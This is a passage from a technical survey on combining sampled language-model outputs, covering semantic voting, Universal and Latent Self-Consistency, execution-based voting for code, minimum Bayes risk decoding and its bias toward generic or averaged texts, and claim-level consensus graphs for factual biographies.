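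Another approach, which takes less compute, turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The program then merges answers whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Paraphrases stay separate if the threshold is too high, but if it is too low, "12 March" and "13 March" may merge even when the question asks for the day.

The order of the answers can also change how they are grouped. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) takes answers one at a time and adds each to the first existing group whose representative is similar enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, and the similarity is 0.85 between answers A and B, 0.85 between B and C, and 0.7 between A and C. If each group's first answer represents it, the order A, B, C produces a group of two and a group of one, while the order B, A, C puts all three together.

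Ahmed and Elafifi set the threshold separately for each prompt. Their program repeatedly merges the two closest groups and records the distance between them. If the distances are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.40, the largest jump is between the last two, so the program sets the threshold halfway between them, at 0.24, and undoes the last merge. A fixed threshold gave the same overall findings in their experiments.

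Grouping answers by meaning and then voting over 32 samples raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on 200 maths problems from 59% to 67.5%. But plain voting did just as well on a set of 50 problems, so the grouping contributed little. On open-ended requests, the method raised quality by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale for any of the three small models tested.

The gain was small mainly because the samples were too similar. Of 64 replies to "Should I buy a horse?", 98% fell into one group. That figure may overstate how much they agreed, since embeddings can group replies that share a template but differ in substance.

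### Asking a model to find the consensus

*Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method, Universal Self-Consistency (USC), that puts all the samples into one prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the others, without explicitly grouping them. USC can compare answers that never match exactly. When a question asks for a list of names, for example, the model can pick the list whose names appear most often in the other lists.

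The table compares USC with greedy decoding and ordinary voting, using eight samples. For BIRD-SQL, a set of database queries, ordinary voting meant running the queries and comparing their results. The TruthfulQA figures measure truthfulness, as judged by another model.

| Model and test | Greedy decoding | Ordinary voting | USC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, GSM8K | 85.7% | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| PaLM 2-L, MATH | 30.8% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
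| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 73.4% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-3.5, MATH | 33.2% | 38.0% | 38.1% |
| GPT-3.5, BIRD-SQL | 42.4% | 45.6% | 45.5% |
| PaLM 2-L, TruthfulQA | 62.1% | not applicable | 67.7% |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 79.8% | not applicable | 82.5% |

USC did about as well as ordinary voting where both were possible, and it also worked on free-form answers.

When Chen and colleagues shuffled the samples five times, PaLM 2-L's accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, even though models that judge the quality of several responses are often influenced by the order in which they see them. Individual selections could still have changed without affecting the overall score much.

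Going from eight samples to 16 lengthened USC's prompt and lowered its accuracy on GSM8K, perhaps because the model had more text to read and more votes to count. Ontalvilla and colleagues found a similar decline on the programming test HumanEval, where USC with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 70.0% with eight samples and 67.5% with 128. With 256 samples, the prompt no longer fitted in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

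Small models may be poor judges even with fewer samples. In Ahmed and Elafifi's test on 50 maths problems, USC over 16 samples from Qwen2.5-3B scored 12 points below a single sample. Their program shortened the samples to fit the prompt, but giving the model the full samples did not improve the results. USC also returns no vote share that a system could use to decide when to abstain.

### Learning which answers match

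Latent Self-Consistency (LSC), the method that Oh and Lee tested for calibration, trains an embedding to recognise matching conclusions. It adds six special tokens to the end of each response and builds the embedding from the model's internal values at those positions. Training moves the embeddings of responses with the same final answer closer together and moves the others further apart. The labels come from the model's own answers, so training doesn't require an answer key. It changes only the special tokens' input embeddings, which total 24,576 numbers in an 8-billion-parameter model.

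If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between responses $i$ and $j$, the score of response $i$ among $N$ samples is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5}.$$

The response with the highest score is selected. The exponential makes close matches count much more than loose ones. A similarity of 1 contributes 7.4, a similarity of 0.5 contributes 2.7, and a similarity of 0 contributes 1. One perfect match and one unrelated response add up to 8.4, compared with 5.4 for two responses with a similarity of 0.5.

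Oh and Lee checked how often each method returned the most common answer among ten samples. The table shows the results on MATH.

| Model | Random sample | USC | LSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2% | 72.2% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 89.4% | 97.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 91.1% | 99.2% |

For the smallest Llama model, USC found the majority answer only slightly more often than a random choice would. LSC was much better at this, and it added at most 0.9% to the running time, while USC added 7% to 18%. But on short answers, LSC was only about as accurate as exact voting, with average scores over six tests within 0.3 percentage points of each other for all three models.

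The special training mattered most for maths. With a general-purpose embedding, the same selection method scored 43.9% on MATH for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 52.6% for LSC and 52.5% for exact voting. General-purpose embeddings may be too insensitive to the final number, or too sensitive to the wording of the reasoning. Ontalvilla and colleagues found evidence for the second explanation. Embedding only the final answers came close to ordinary voting, while embedding the whole responses consistently did worse.

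Longer answers are still hard to sort into groups. One version of LSC estimates the size of the majority group and ignores responses outside it. With 20 samples on TruthfulQA, Oh and Lee found that this version returned a majority answer 87.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the basic version. They suggest that the boundaries between open-ended answers are less clear. They used GPT-4.1 to identify the majority answers, so both figures also depend on its classifications.

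### Running programs to compare them

Two programs can look different and still do the same thing. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) points out that no general method can decide whether any two programs always behave alike. In practice, a system runs all the sampled programs on the same inputs and groups those with the same outputs. This doesn't require the correct outputs.

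In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) tested this with three Gemini models, drawing 50 programs for each problem. A language model first listed ten kinds of input, such as an empty list or a sorted list with duplicates, then wrote five examples of each. The researchers grouped together programs whose outputs, or types of error, matched on all 50 inputs.

The researchers compared this with a stricter rule that discards any program that fails on any input. Across nine settings on the HumanEval+ test, the strict rule scored 44–77%, while grouping that kept the errors scored 92–99%. The strict rule scored lower because generated inputs can be invalid for the problem, so even a correct program may fail on one. If every program fails at least once, the rule returns nothing.

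The gap is large mostly because the strict rule performs poorly. Taking the first program with valid syntax scored 91–97% on the same problems. On a second test, MBPP+, grouping beat the first valid program in two of nine settings, tied in two and did slightly worse in five.

The choice of inputs mattered more than the exact voting rule. For Gemini 3 Flash, grouping scored 97.2% when the model planned the kinds of input before writing them and 95.8% when it wrote them directly. Grouping scored 89.4% with random inputs and 86.6% with only the few examples in the problem statement. With too few inputs, a program that fails only on an empty list can end up in the same group as correct programs.

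### Partial credit for near matches

Minimum Bayes risk with a graded utility function does not require sorting answers into separate groups. Bertsch and colleagues compare it to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate. Each sample partly supports similar answers, so different wordings of the same answer raise each other's scores.

This works only if the utility scores paraphrases as more similar than answers with different meanings. Suppose any two correct wordings in the film example have a similarity of 0.9. The table shows the average scores of "90 minutes" and "100 minutes" for different similarities between right and wrong answers.

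| Similarity between right and wrong answers | Score of "90 minutes" | Score of "100 minutes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

Above a similarity of 0.85, the wrong answer wins again. A score based on shared words could easily cause this, since "90 minutes" shares a word with "100 minutes" but none with "an hour and a half". A learned score can have a similar weakness. Bertsch and colleagues cite a finding by Amrhein and Sennrich that selecting translations with COMET, a learned quality score, led to more errors in names and numbers because COMET was not sensitive enough to them.

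Partial credit can also help when programs agree on most inputs. In *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) score each program by counting how many of its outputs match those of the other programs. Suppose three programs agree on nine of ten inputs but each handles the tenth, an empty list, differently. Two other programs share a bug and agree on all ten, but never match the first three. Exact grouping picks the buggy pair. With partial credit, each of the first three programs scores 18 and each buggy program scores 10. But the first three are tied, and at most one of them handles the empty list correctly.

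On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, this method raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 30.8% with a single sample to 41.2% with 64 samples. Launer and colleagues used the benchmark's own test inputs, so they did not have to generate good ones.

### Do correct answers split more than wrong ones?

Vote splitting does the most damage if correct answers have more wordings than wrong ones. There is no obvious reason to expect this for simple answers. "100 minutes" can also be written as "an hour and forty minutes", and the number of natural wordings depends more on the kind of answer than on whether it is true. An error that repeats a common misconception might come in a stock phrase, but that is speculation.

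These experiments give only indirect evidence, because they measure how merging differently worded answers changes accuracy, not how many wordings each answer has. On TriviaQA's trivia questions, replacing exact voting with LSC raised accuracy from 72.7% to 74.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, lowered it from 56.1% to 55.5% for Qwen3-8B and left it at 86.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. On Python data-analysis tasks, Chen and colleagues raised accuracy from 29.8% to 30.3% by comparing program outputs less strictly. Splitting votes between wordings therefore either rarely decides these votes or hurts correct and wrong answers about equally.

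Programs are a clearer case. Correct programs can have very different code, but all of them should give the same outputs on valid inputs, while wrong programs agree only if they make matching mistakes. Comparing outputs should therefore group correct programs together more than wrong ones. Jiang and colleagues also grouped programs by their code, after standardising variable names and formatting. Grouping by outputs did better by 1.8 to 3.1 percentage points in three settings. This fits the prediction, but the difference is only three to five problems out of 164.

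Merging answers that mean the same thing corrects the vote count, but the corrected count can favor a wrong answer. If the film were actually 100 minutes long, exact matching would return the correct answer by luck, and merging would replace it with a wrong one. Merging also cannot help when a wrong answer has more votes in total than the correct one. This often happened in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, where the answers were single letters and there were almost no different wordings to merge.

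## Why does minimum Bayes risk choose generic or averaged texts?

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) gives partial credit to near matches, which helps different wordings of one answer. It can also help a vague answer, which gets partial credit from specific answers that contradict each other.

Suppose a model captions a photograph "a red car" 40% of the time, "a blue car" 35% of the time and "a car" 25% of the time. The similarity score is 1 for identical captions, 0.7 between "a car" and either of the other captions, and 0.3 between "a red car" and "a blue car". To get each caption's score in the table, we multiply its similarity to each sampled caption by the sampled caption's probability and add up the results.

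| Candidate | Credit from "a red car" | Credit from "a blue car" | Credit from "a car" | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a red car" | 0.400 | 0.105 | 0.175 | 0.680 |
| "a blue car" | 0.120 | 0.350 | 0.175 | 0.645 |
| "a car" | 0.280 | 0.245 | 0.250 | 0.775 |

A majority vote returns "a red car". MBR returns "a car", the least common caption and the least informative.

The vague caption, "a car", can win even if it is very rare. With 53 red samples, 46 blue ones and a single "a car", it scores 0.703, against 0.675 for "a red car". The vague caption loses when one colour clearly dominates. If the probability of "a car" stays at 25%, "a red car" wins once its own probability passes about 54%.

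Leaving out the colour is sensible if the photograph is too dark to show it. If the car is clearly red, MBR has dropped a correct detail that the most common caption included. The calculation is the same in both cases because it compares the captions with each other, not with the photograph.

### Consensus captions

*Exploring Nearest Neighbor Approaches for Image Captioning* (Devlin, Gupta and colleagues, 2015) gives an early account of this trade-off. The system it describes captioned each new photograph by reusing a caption that a person had written for a similar one. It first found the most similar photographs, typically between 50 and 200, in a collection of 82,783 that had five captions each. From the captions of those photographs, it chose the one with the highest average similarity to the rest, which the researchers called the "consensus" caption. The selection rule was the same as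 in MBR, although the candidates described other photographs.

Devlin and colleagues described adding detail to a caption as a trade-off between risk and reward. Calling a car red improves the caption if the car is red, but makes it much worse if the car is blue. They expected a varied set of similar photographs to produce a generic caption and a uniform set to produce a specific one.

They did not test that prediction directly, but they asked people to compare the captions with human ones. The table also gives each system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with the human captions. CIDEr is a similar score that gives more weight to rare phrases.

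| System | At least as good as a human caption | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus caption, chosen with BLEU | 27.6% | 26.0 |
| Consensus caption, chosen with CIDEr | 26.5% | 25.1 |
| A system that wrote new captions | 34.0% | 25.7 |

People clearly preferred the new captions, although the BLEU scores were nearly equal. On the benchmark's official test set, the consensus captions scored higher on BLEU than captions written by people (27.9 against 21.7). A caption that resembles many others can therefore get a high similarity score without being a good description.

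These ratings reflect more than vagueness, since a borrowed caption may also describe something that is not in the new photograph. Choosing captions with CIDEr seemed to give more detail, such as "in the ocean" in a caption about a surfer, but the ratings did not improve.

### Averages and peaks

A numerical example shows the effect of the scoring rule. Suppose a model estimates how long a stew takes to cook, and 60% of its samples give 20 minutes, based on a pressure cooker, while 40% give 70 minutes, based on an ordinary pot.

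If the score is the negative squared error, the best estimate is the mean. For an estimate $h$ and a random sample $Y$ with mean $\mu$,

$$\mathbb{E}[(h - Y)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (h - \mu)^2,$$

which is smallest when $h = \mu$. Here the mean is 40 minutes, which is wrong for both methods.

A different score is the kernel $e^{-(h-y)^2/2w^2}$, which is close to 1 when $h$ and $y$ are close and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. The width $w$ sets how quickly it falls.

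| Estimate | Average squared error | Average similarity, $w = 5$ | Average similarity, $w = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 40 minutes | 600 | almost 0 | 0.89 |
| 70 minutes | 1,500 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The narrow kernel selects 20 minutes, the larger of the two peaks, while the wide kernel behaves like squared error and favours the middle. Majority voting uses the narrowest possible kernel, which counts only exact matches.

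Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli (2025), in *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, use a similar two-peaked example to explain what can go wrong with text. They add that a system choosing only among samples will usually pick one at the edge of a group, because few or no samples lie at the mean. If the stew estimates ranged from 10 to 30 minutes and from 60 to 80, with the same mean of 40, minimizing squared error would select 30, which is a possible time for a pressure cooker but not a typical one.

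### When valid replies differ in kind

Translations of a sentence mostly resemble each other, but replies to a request can differ in kind. In an example from Eikema and colleagues, a customer's new Wi-Fi router keeps dropping the connection. The prompt tells the model to reply with either steps for fixing it or a draft email requesting a replacement, but not both.

Of the six candidates, two give steps, three are emails, and one gives a few steps followed by a line to send to the shop. The similarity scores come from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how well one text matches another. Standard MBR selects the mixed reply, even though that reply breaks the instruction. The mixed reply resembles both groups, just as "a car" resembles texts naming either colour.

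The researchers built 3,000 sets of replies with a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to see how often different kinds of reply interfere with each other. A third of the sets varied the purpose of the reply (to inform, ask, instruct or make an offer), a third varied its emotion (six emotions, including anger and surprise), and a third varied its format (a sentence, paragraph, list or table). Each set contained 25 replies of each kind it covered, for a total of 350,000 replies.

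The researchers ran MBR on each whole set, then checked whether MBR would have chosen the same reply from that reply's group alone.

| Similarity score | Purpose | Emotion | Format | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.363 |
| BLEURT | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.483 |

More than half of the time, the reply MBR chose was not the best representative of its own group. MBR still did far better than chance, since a random choice from a group of 25 would match the group's best reply only 4% of the time. But the full rankings within a group correlated only weakly with the rankings over the whole set. The average correlation was 0.14 for BLEURT and 0.08 for BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations of their words.

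The test measures how often the other groups changed MBR's choice, but not how often MBR picks a mixed reply like the one about the router, because the model wrote every reply to fit one kind. The groups were also all the same size, whereas a real model may strongly favour one kind of reply, which would leave less to average.

Eikema and colleagues also base their measure on the assumption that a speaker first chooses a kind of reply and then tries to give a good one of that kind. The measure therefore counts a reply that suits several kinds fairly well as a failure, even if a reader would be happy with it.

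### Three repairs

Eikema and colleagues tested three ways to stop different kinds of reply from influencing each other.

The simplest is a cut-off, which replaces every similarity below a threshold with zero or a small constant. In the caption example, a threshold of 0.8 leaves only exact matches, so "a red car" wins. A threshold of 0.5 has the opposite effect because it removes the similarity between the two captions that name a colour but keeps their similarity to "a car". The score of "a red car" falls from 0.680 to 0.575 while that of "a car" stays at 0.775, so the vague caption wins by more than it does without a cut-off.

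Clustering sorts the samples into groups, keeps the largest group and runs MBR inside it. Devlin and colleagues had similarly compared captions only within a well-matched subset, which kept outliers from affecting the choice. The third repair multiplies the similarity of two replies by a second score for how alike they are in kind, so it needs no fixed groups. An embedding model trained to recognise purposes, emotions and formats provides the second score.

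On the constructed sets, clustering raised the share of selected texts that were best in their own group by 37 percentage points with BERTScore and 28 with BLEURT. The embedding method did slightly better, while the cut-off method raised the share by only 12 and 6 points. Clustering and the embedding method had an advantage because their embedding model had been trained on labelled examples of the same purposes, emotions and formats.

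The researchers then tried the repairs on ordinary requests, drawing 30 samples for each. The judge model Prometheus compared the selected replies with those of text-davinci-003 on AlpacaEval and GPT-4o on MT-Bench, both older OpenAI models. The table shows how often Prometheus preferred the selected reply.

| Benchmark | Standard MBR | Cut-off | Clustering | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 96.5% | 96.1% | 97.0% | 96.1% |
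| MT-Bench, single turn | 76.3% | 90.0% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
| MT-Bench, several turns | 71.3% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.4% |

The cut-off produced the largest gain, 13.7 points, on single-turn MT-Bench. That benchmark has only 80 questions, so the gain amounts to 11 of them. The cut-off slightly lowered the score in the other two rows, and it had been the weakest of the three methods on the constructed sets. The best reply of its kind is evidently not always the one the judge prefers.

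The judge is another reason for caution. It preferred a 13-billion-parameter model to GPT-4o three quarters of the time even before any repair, and Eikema and colleagues note that such judges may favour longer or more elaborate replies. Their explanation also predicts larger gains on requests with more varied replies, but they found no clear trend.

### Biases in the similarity score

The similarity score can also bias the choice towards texts of a certain length or common words. We can see this in the car captions using two simple word-overlap scores. Precision is the share of the candidate's words that also appear in the other caption, and recall is the share of the other caption's words that appear in the candidate.

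| Candidate | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| "a red car" | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| "a blue car" | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| "a car" | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Scoring by precision selects "a car", because a short caption contains little that could fail to match the other captions, while scoring by recall selects "a red car", because a longer caption covers more of what the others contain.

Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, found the same pattern in real translations. From German to French, the human translations averaged 20.2 tokens. MBR chose translations averaging 18.0 tokens when its character-overlap score was weighted towards precision, and 20.9 when it was weighted towards recall. When the two were balanced, the translations were still too short, averaging 19.4 tokens.

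MBR also overused common words, though less than beam search, the standard method that keeps only a few promising candidates at each step. Müller and Sennrich explain that rare words appear in few samples, so a translation that contains one matches fewer of the other samples. Individual samples used common and rare words at about the right rates, but they were the worst translations overall.

Trained metrics avoid some of these problems but introduce others. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used COMET to choose among 100 translations. One German sentence says that a musician left a band in 1970, but MBR chose a translation that gave the year as 1980. In several such cases, most of the samples had the correct number or name.

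Even when most samples have the right year, minimum Bayes risk can choose a translation with the wrong one if the year barely affects the similarity score. Suppose 90% of samples have the correct year, 1970, and two otherwise identical translations with different years have a similarity of 0.99. The correct translation then averages 0.999 and the wrong one 0.991. A slightly smoother phrase elsewhere in the wrong translation could easily make up the 0.008 difference.

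Amrhein and Sennrich checked the numbers in about 2,000 sentences by hand. They found genuine errors in 4.4% of translations chosen using BLEU, 7.2% with one version of COMET and 16.6% with a later version. Retraining the first version on artificial examples of such errors helped only partly. On names in German translations, its accuracy score rose from 54 to 60, while beam search scored 70.

Selecting outputs with a metric can also raise the score on that metric by more than quality improves. In *Mining for meaning*, Duta, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2018) had 16 networks caption each video and used CIDEr to find the caption closest to the others. This raised the CIDEr score from 46.2 for the best single network to 52.1, a relative gain of 13%. On METEOR, which was not used for selection, the gain was only 3%.

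Testing with a different score does not fully solve this. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) drew 128 translations per passage from Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them with various learned scores. The chosen translations often beat greedy decoding on other learned scores, but human raters generally did not rate them higher, and for some language pairs rated them significantly worse.

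In one example from Kovacs and colleagues, a Chinese seller says that a parcel has not gone out yet but can go that afternoon. Two of the scores selected a fluent translation that says the seller does not have the item in stock. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR used to help mainly by making translations more fluent, and that newer models are already fluent without it.

The researchers got better results by combining several scores, ranking the 128 samples by each score and taking the sample with the best average rank. Raters judged these translations significantly better than greedy ones, probably because different scores have different errors. Only one person rated each translation, so the individual comparisons are less certain. *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) shows that researchers are still looking for remedies.

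### Generic, hedged and averaged outputs

MBR can choose three kinds of output that are easy to confuse. A generic output, such as "a car", leaves out detail. A hedged output presents the alternatives together, such as "a red or blue car" or the router reply with both steps and an email. An averaged output is the one closest to the rest, and it can be as detailed as any other, such as a cooking time of exactly 40 minutes.

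Averaging is the best-supported explanation. It follows from the formula, and the experiments confirm that it affects real choices. In the 3,000 sets of replies, the presence of other groups often changed which reply won. Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues had also found that MBR scores fell as replies got further from the centre of the samples.

The evidence for generic outputs is narrower. The bias towards common words is a direct sign of blandness, but Müller and Sennrich measured it in small translation models with scores based on surface overlap. None of these experiments measured how much detail MBR removes from a current model's replies. The router reply clearly illustrates hedged outputs, but it is only one example.

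Some generic replies come from a rule more cautious than MBR. In *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity*, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) used two rules to select among 32 replies from a model that tutors students in maths. Another model estimated the probability that each teaching strategy was appropriate, and a judge scored how well each reply fitted each strategy. One rule chose the reply with the highest average score, weighted by those probabilities. The more cautious rule chose the reply whose lowest score across the plausible strategies was highest.

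A reward model rated the first rule's replies above ordinary samples 54.3% of the time, but the second rule's only 39.3% of the time. More than half of the time, the plausible strategies included giving a generic response or telling the student the solution. These tended to score worst, so the second rule often optimised for them.

The same worst-case rule would choose "a car" even if 90% of the captions were "a red car", because the lowest similarity of "a car" to any caption is 0.7, while the lowest for a caption naming either colour is 0.3. Averaging takes into account that one colour is much more likely. Daheim and Gurevych's result shows that averaging need not produce generic replies when the score measures something useful. But they averaged over strategies, not over pairs of replies, so their result doesn't show that standard MBR avoids generic replies.

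### What MBR does well

MBR has often beaten the alternatives in human evaluations. Kovacs and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which raters preferred translations chosen by MBR, or by a related method that scores each sample separately, over greedy translations. Amrhein and Sennrich cite a study in which people preferred MBR with BLEURT to beam search. The later results with Gemini suggest that this advantage shrinks as the ordinary output improves, unless the selection uses several scores.

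Choosing the output closest to the other samples also helps avoid strange outputs. Müller and Sennrich trained translation models on data in which some of the "translations" were copies of the source. When about 10% of the examples were copies, roughly half of the beam-search outputs were copies, compared with less than 10% for MBR. A copy can be the most probable single output and still look nothing like the other samples. MBR also reduced hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source) when the models translated unfamiliar kinds of text.

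In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) pooled the outputs of several models and chose the output with the highest average similarity across the pool. They report fewer hallucinations, and larger gains when the models' outputs were more varied. The average similarity also helped them decide when to return no answer.

Standard MBR can only return a compromise that the model sampled. If no sample combines steps with an email, MBR can't return the mixed reply about the router, whatever similarity score it uses. A large pool is more likely to contain a compromise, and in the caption example one vague caption in 100 was enough for MBR to choose it.

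If a user can look at several outputs, the system does not have to choose a single centre. *Generating Diverse and High-Quality Texts by Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Jinnai, Honda and colleagues, 2024) found that taking the outputs with the highest MBR scores often gives near-duplicates. As an alternative, it tested choosing several centres together so that every sample is close to at least one of them.

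When asked for two captions, this method picks "a red car" and "a blue car". Matching each sample to the closer of the two gives an average similarity of 0.925, compared with 0.895 for "a red car" and "a car". The method chooses the vague caption only when a single caption has to represent all the samples. Jinnai and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for similar outputs. In translation, this gave more variety than beam-search methods at the same average quality, and the best output in each set was slightly closer to the human translation than the best output from standard MBR.

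### Answers that no sample gave

For some structured answers, a program can compute the best compromise instead of searching for it among the samples. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) convert each response into a form such as a set of answers or a list of facts, then calculate the result with the lowest average error.

Suppose a model names the oceans that border the United States. One sample lists the Pacific and Atlantic, another the Pacific and Arctic, and a third the Atlantic and Arctic. The error between two lists is the number of oceans that appear in only one of them. Any two samples differ by two oceans. A list of all three oceans differs from every sample by only one, and it is the correct answer, though no sample gave it.

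For this kind of error, the best set contains every item that appears in at least half of the samples. This set can be empty. For example, if three samples each contain a different ocean, no ocean appears in at least half of them, so the method returns nothing. Tomov and colleagues treat this as a useful way to abstain.

The method was tested on four Gemma and Qwen models with 20 samples per question. On questions with several correct answers, it lowered the average error from the best available sample's 0.84 to 0.73 with the smallest Gemma model, and from 0.55 to 0.53 with the largest Qwen model. The gains were largest when the samples disagreed most. But F1, a score that balances missing answers against wrong ones, improved by at most 0.006.

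For summaries, the method broke each sample into simple relations, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and kept those that at least half of the samples contained. This gave the lowest error for all four models, but for each model, greedy decoding or another ordinary method had a higher F1 score. A likely reason is that the rule drops correct relations that only a minority of samples mention, just as MBR dropped the colour of the car.

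Free text is harder because a program cannot average sentences directly. Tomov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of sampled translations instead, but the average did not correspond to any text. They had to use the nearest sample to get a translation they could score with COMET, and the results were about the same as with beam search.

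## What does consensus remove from long factual answers?

A biography may contain 20 or more separate claims, and a sample that gets most of them right can still include an invented date or prize. A system that selects a whole text by minimum Bayes risk keeps any inventions it contains. Several methods therefore vote on individual claims. They split the sampled answers into claims, count how many samples support each one, and write a new answer from the claims with support above a threshold.

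Suppose five samples describe the same little-known chemist.

| Claim | True? | Samples that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| She was a chemist | Yes | 5 |
| She taught in Lisbon | Yes | 4 |
| She wrote a textbook on dyes | Yes | 2 |
| She was born in 1921 | No | 2 |
| She studied in Paris | No | 1 |
| She married a painter | No | 1 |

Keeping every claim gives three true ones and three false ones, so precision (the share of claims that are true) is 50%. Keeping only claims that appear in at least two samples removes the false claims about Paris and the painter, which raises precision to 75% without losing any true claims. Requiring three samples removes the false birth year but also the true claim about the textbook, so precision reaches 100% but the biography contains only two facts. Since any answer can gain precision by leaving things out, a fair test also has to count the true claims that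 remain.

### Consensus graphs

Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called consensus graphs (ConGrs) in *Sample, Align, Synthesize*. Samples from a chat model often share phrases in the same order, and ConGrs uses these phrases as fixed points for comparing the rest of the text.

The program aligns the samples word by word using the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists use to compare protein sequences. The algorithm adds points for matching words, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and finds the alignment with the highest score. Phrases that all the samples share serve as fixed points. Where the samples differ between those points, a second language model, GPT-4.1 mini, groups the alternatives that mean the same thing. The program then counts how many samples contain each meaning.

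A threshold, $\tau$, sets the share of samples that a passage needs to pass. With five samples, a threshold of 0.3 requires two of them and 0.5 requires three. The program joins the passages that pass, and the second model turns them into fluent text or declines to answer if only a fragment remains. Ghosh and colleagues checked this last step on 100 biographies and found that it had dropped five claims, changed two and added two.

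Some unsupported details can remain in the final answer. The second model is instructed to treat two passages as equivalent if one contains all the information in the other, and the program keeps the longest version. If one sample gives a birthplace and date and two give only the birthplace, the date may count as supported by all three.

The main test covered biographies of 100 people, with five samples for each. An automatic checker compared the facts with Wikipedia. The table shows averages over five runs.

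| Model and method | Precision | Supported facts | Unsupported facts | People answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, average sample | 68.1% | 19.2 | 8.5 | 97% |
| ConGrs, threshold 0.3 | 71.5% | 20.8 | 6.0 | 92% |
| ConGrs, threshold 0.5 | 79.5% | 17.5 | 3.0 | 85% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, average sample | 64.1% | 16.4 | 6.5 | 59% |
| ConGrs, threshold 0.3 | 82.7% | 22.2 | 2.7 | 46% |
| ConGrs, threshold 0.5 | 84.5% | 18.4 | 1.8 | 43% |
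| OLMo-2-32B, average sample | 74.0% | 26.0 | 7.8 | 98% |
| ConGrs, threshold 0.3 | 81.5% | 26.8 | 4.6 | 92% |
| ConGrs, threshold 0.5 | 86.2% | 18.7 | 2.8 | 83% |

The lower threshold improved precision and slightly increased the number of supported facts for Qwen and OLMo, because the new biography can combine facts from different samples. Choosing one whole sample by minimum Bayes risk raised precision by only about two to four points.

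Part of the improvement comes from skipping people the model describes less accurately. Qwen's original samples about the people ConGrs declined to write about at the lower threshold had an average precision of 31%. Leaving those people out would by itself raise Qwen's average from 68% to about 70% or 71%, which is at least half of the gain in the table. Llama's gain was large, but ConGrs wrote about fewer than half of the people.

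Declining is the right response when a prompt asks for scientific references supporting a false statement. Another test used prompts of this kind. Qwen's samples complied 76% of the time, but ConGrs answered only 19% of the prompts at the lower threshold and 11% at the higher one.

### Are the removed claims mostly false?

Claims that appear in only one sample are mostly false, but claims with more support are often true. Ghosh and colleagues used Qwen to generate ten sample biographies for each of 25 people, then varied the share of samples that had to support a passage for it to be kept. Raising this threshold from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, removes passages that only one sample supports. This table shows what such steps removed from the average biography.

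| Support for the removed passages | Supported facts removed | Unsupported facts removed | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 samples | 3.9 | 9.9 | 72% |
| 3 of 10 samples | 2.0 | 2.5 | 56% |
| 4 of 10 samples | 2.0 | 1.2 | 37% |

The table leaves out steps at which ConGrs also stopped answering for some people, because that would also change the averages. The percentages are rough because they are based on only 25 people. They may also overstate how many removed claims were false, because a true but obscure fact may be missing from Wikipedia.

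The main test shows a similar pattern. Its counts appear to cover only the biographies that ConGrs wrote. If the people it skipped are counted as having zero facts, the stricter threshold left OLMo with about ten fewer supported facts per person than an average sample, but only about five fewer unsupported ones. For Qwen and Llama, it removed more unsupported facts than supported ones.

Strict thresholds are most useful for obscure people. For people whose Wikipedia pages get the most views, Ghosh and colleagues found that even the loosest threshold added very few unsupported claims and many supported ones. Samples about a famous person may differ because there are many true things to mention.

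The number of supported facts is also an imperfect measure of useful information. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, point out that this kind of score counts true claims that are irrelevant to the question. When they excluded such claims in their tests of models trained to be more factual, precision fell by 4 to 15 points.

### Earlier ways of combining answers

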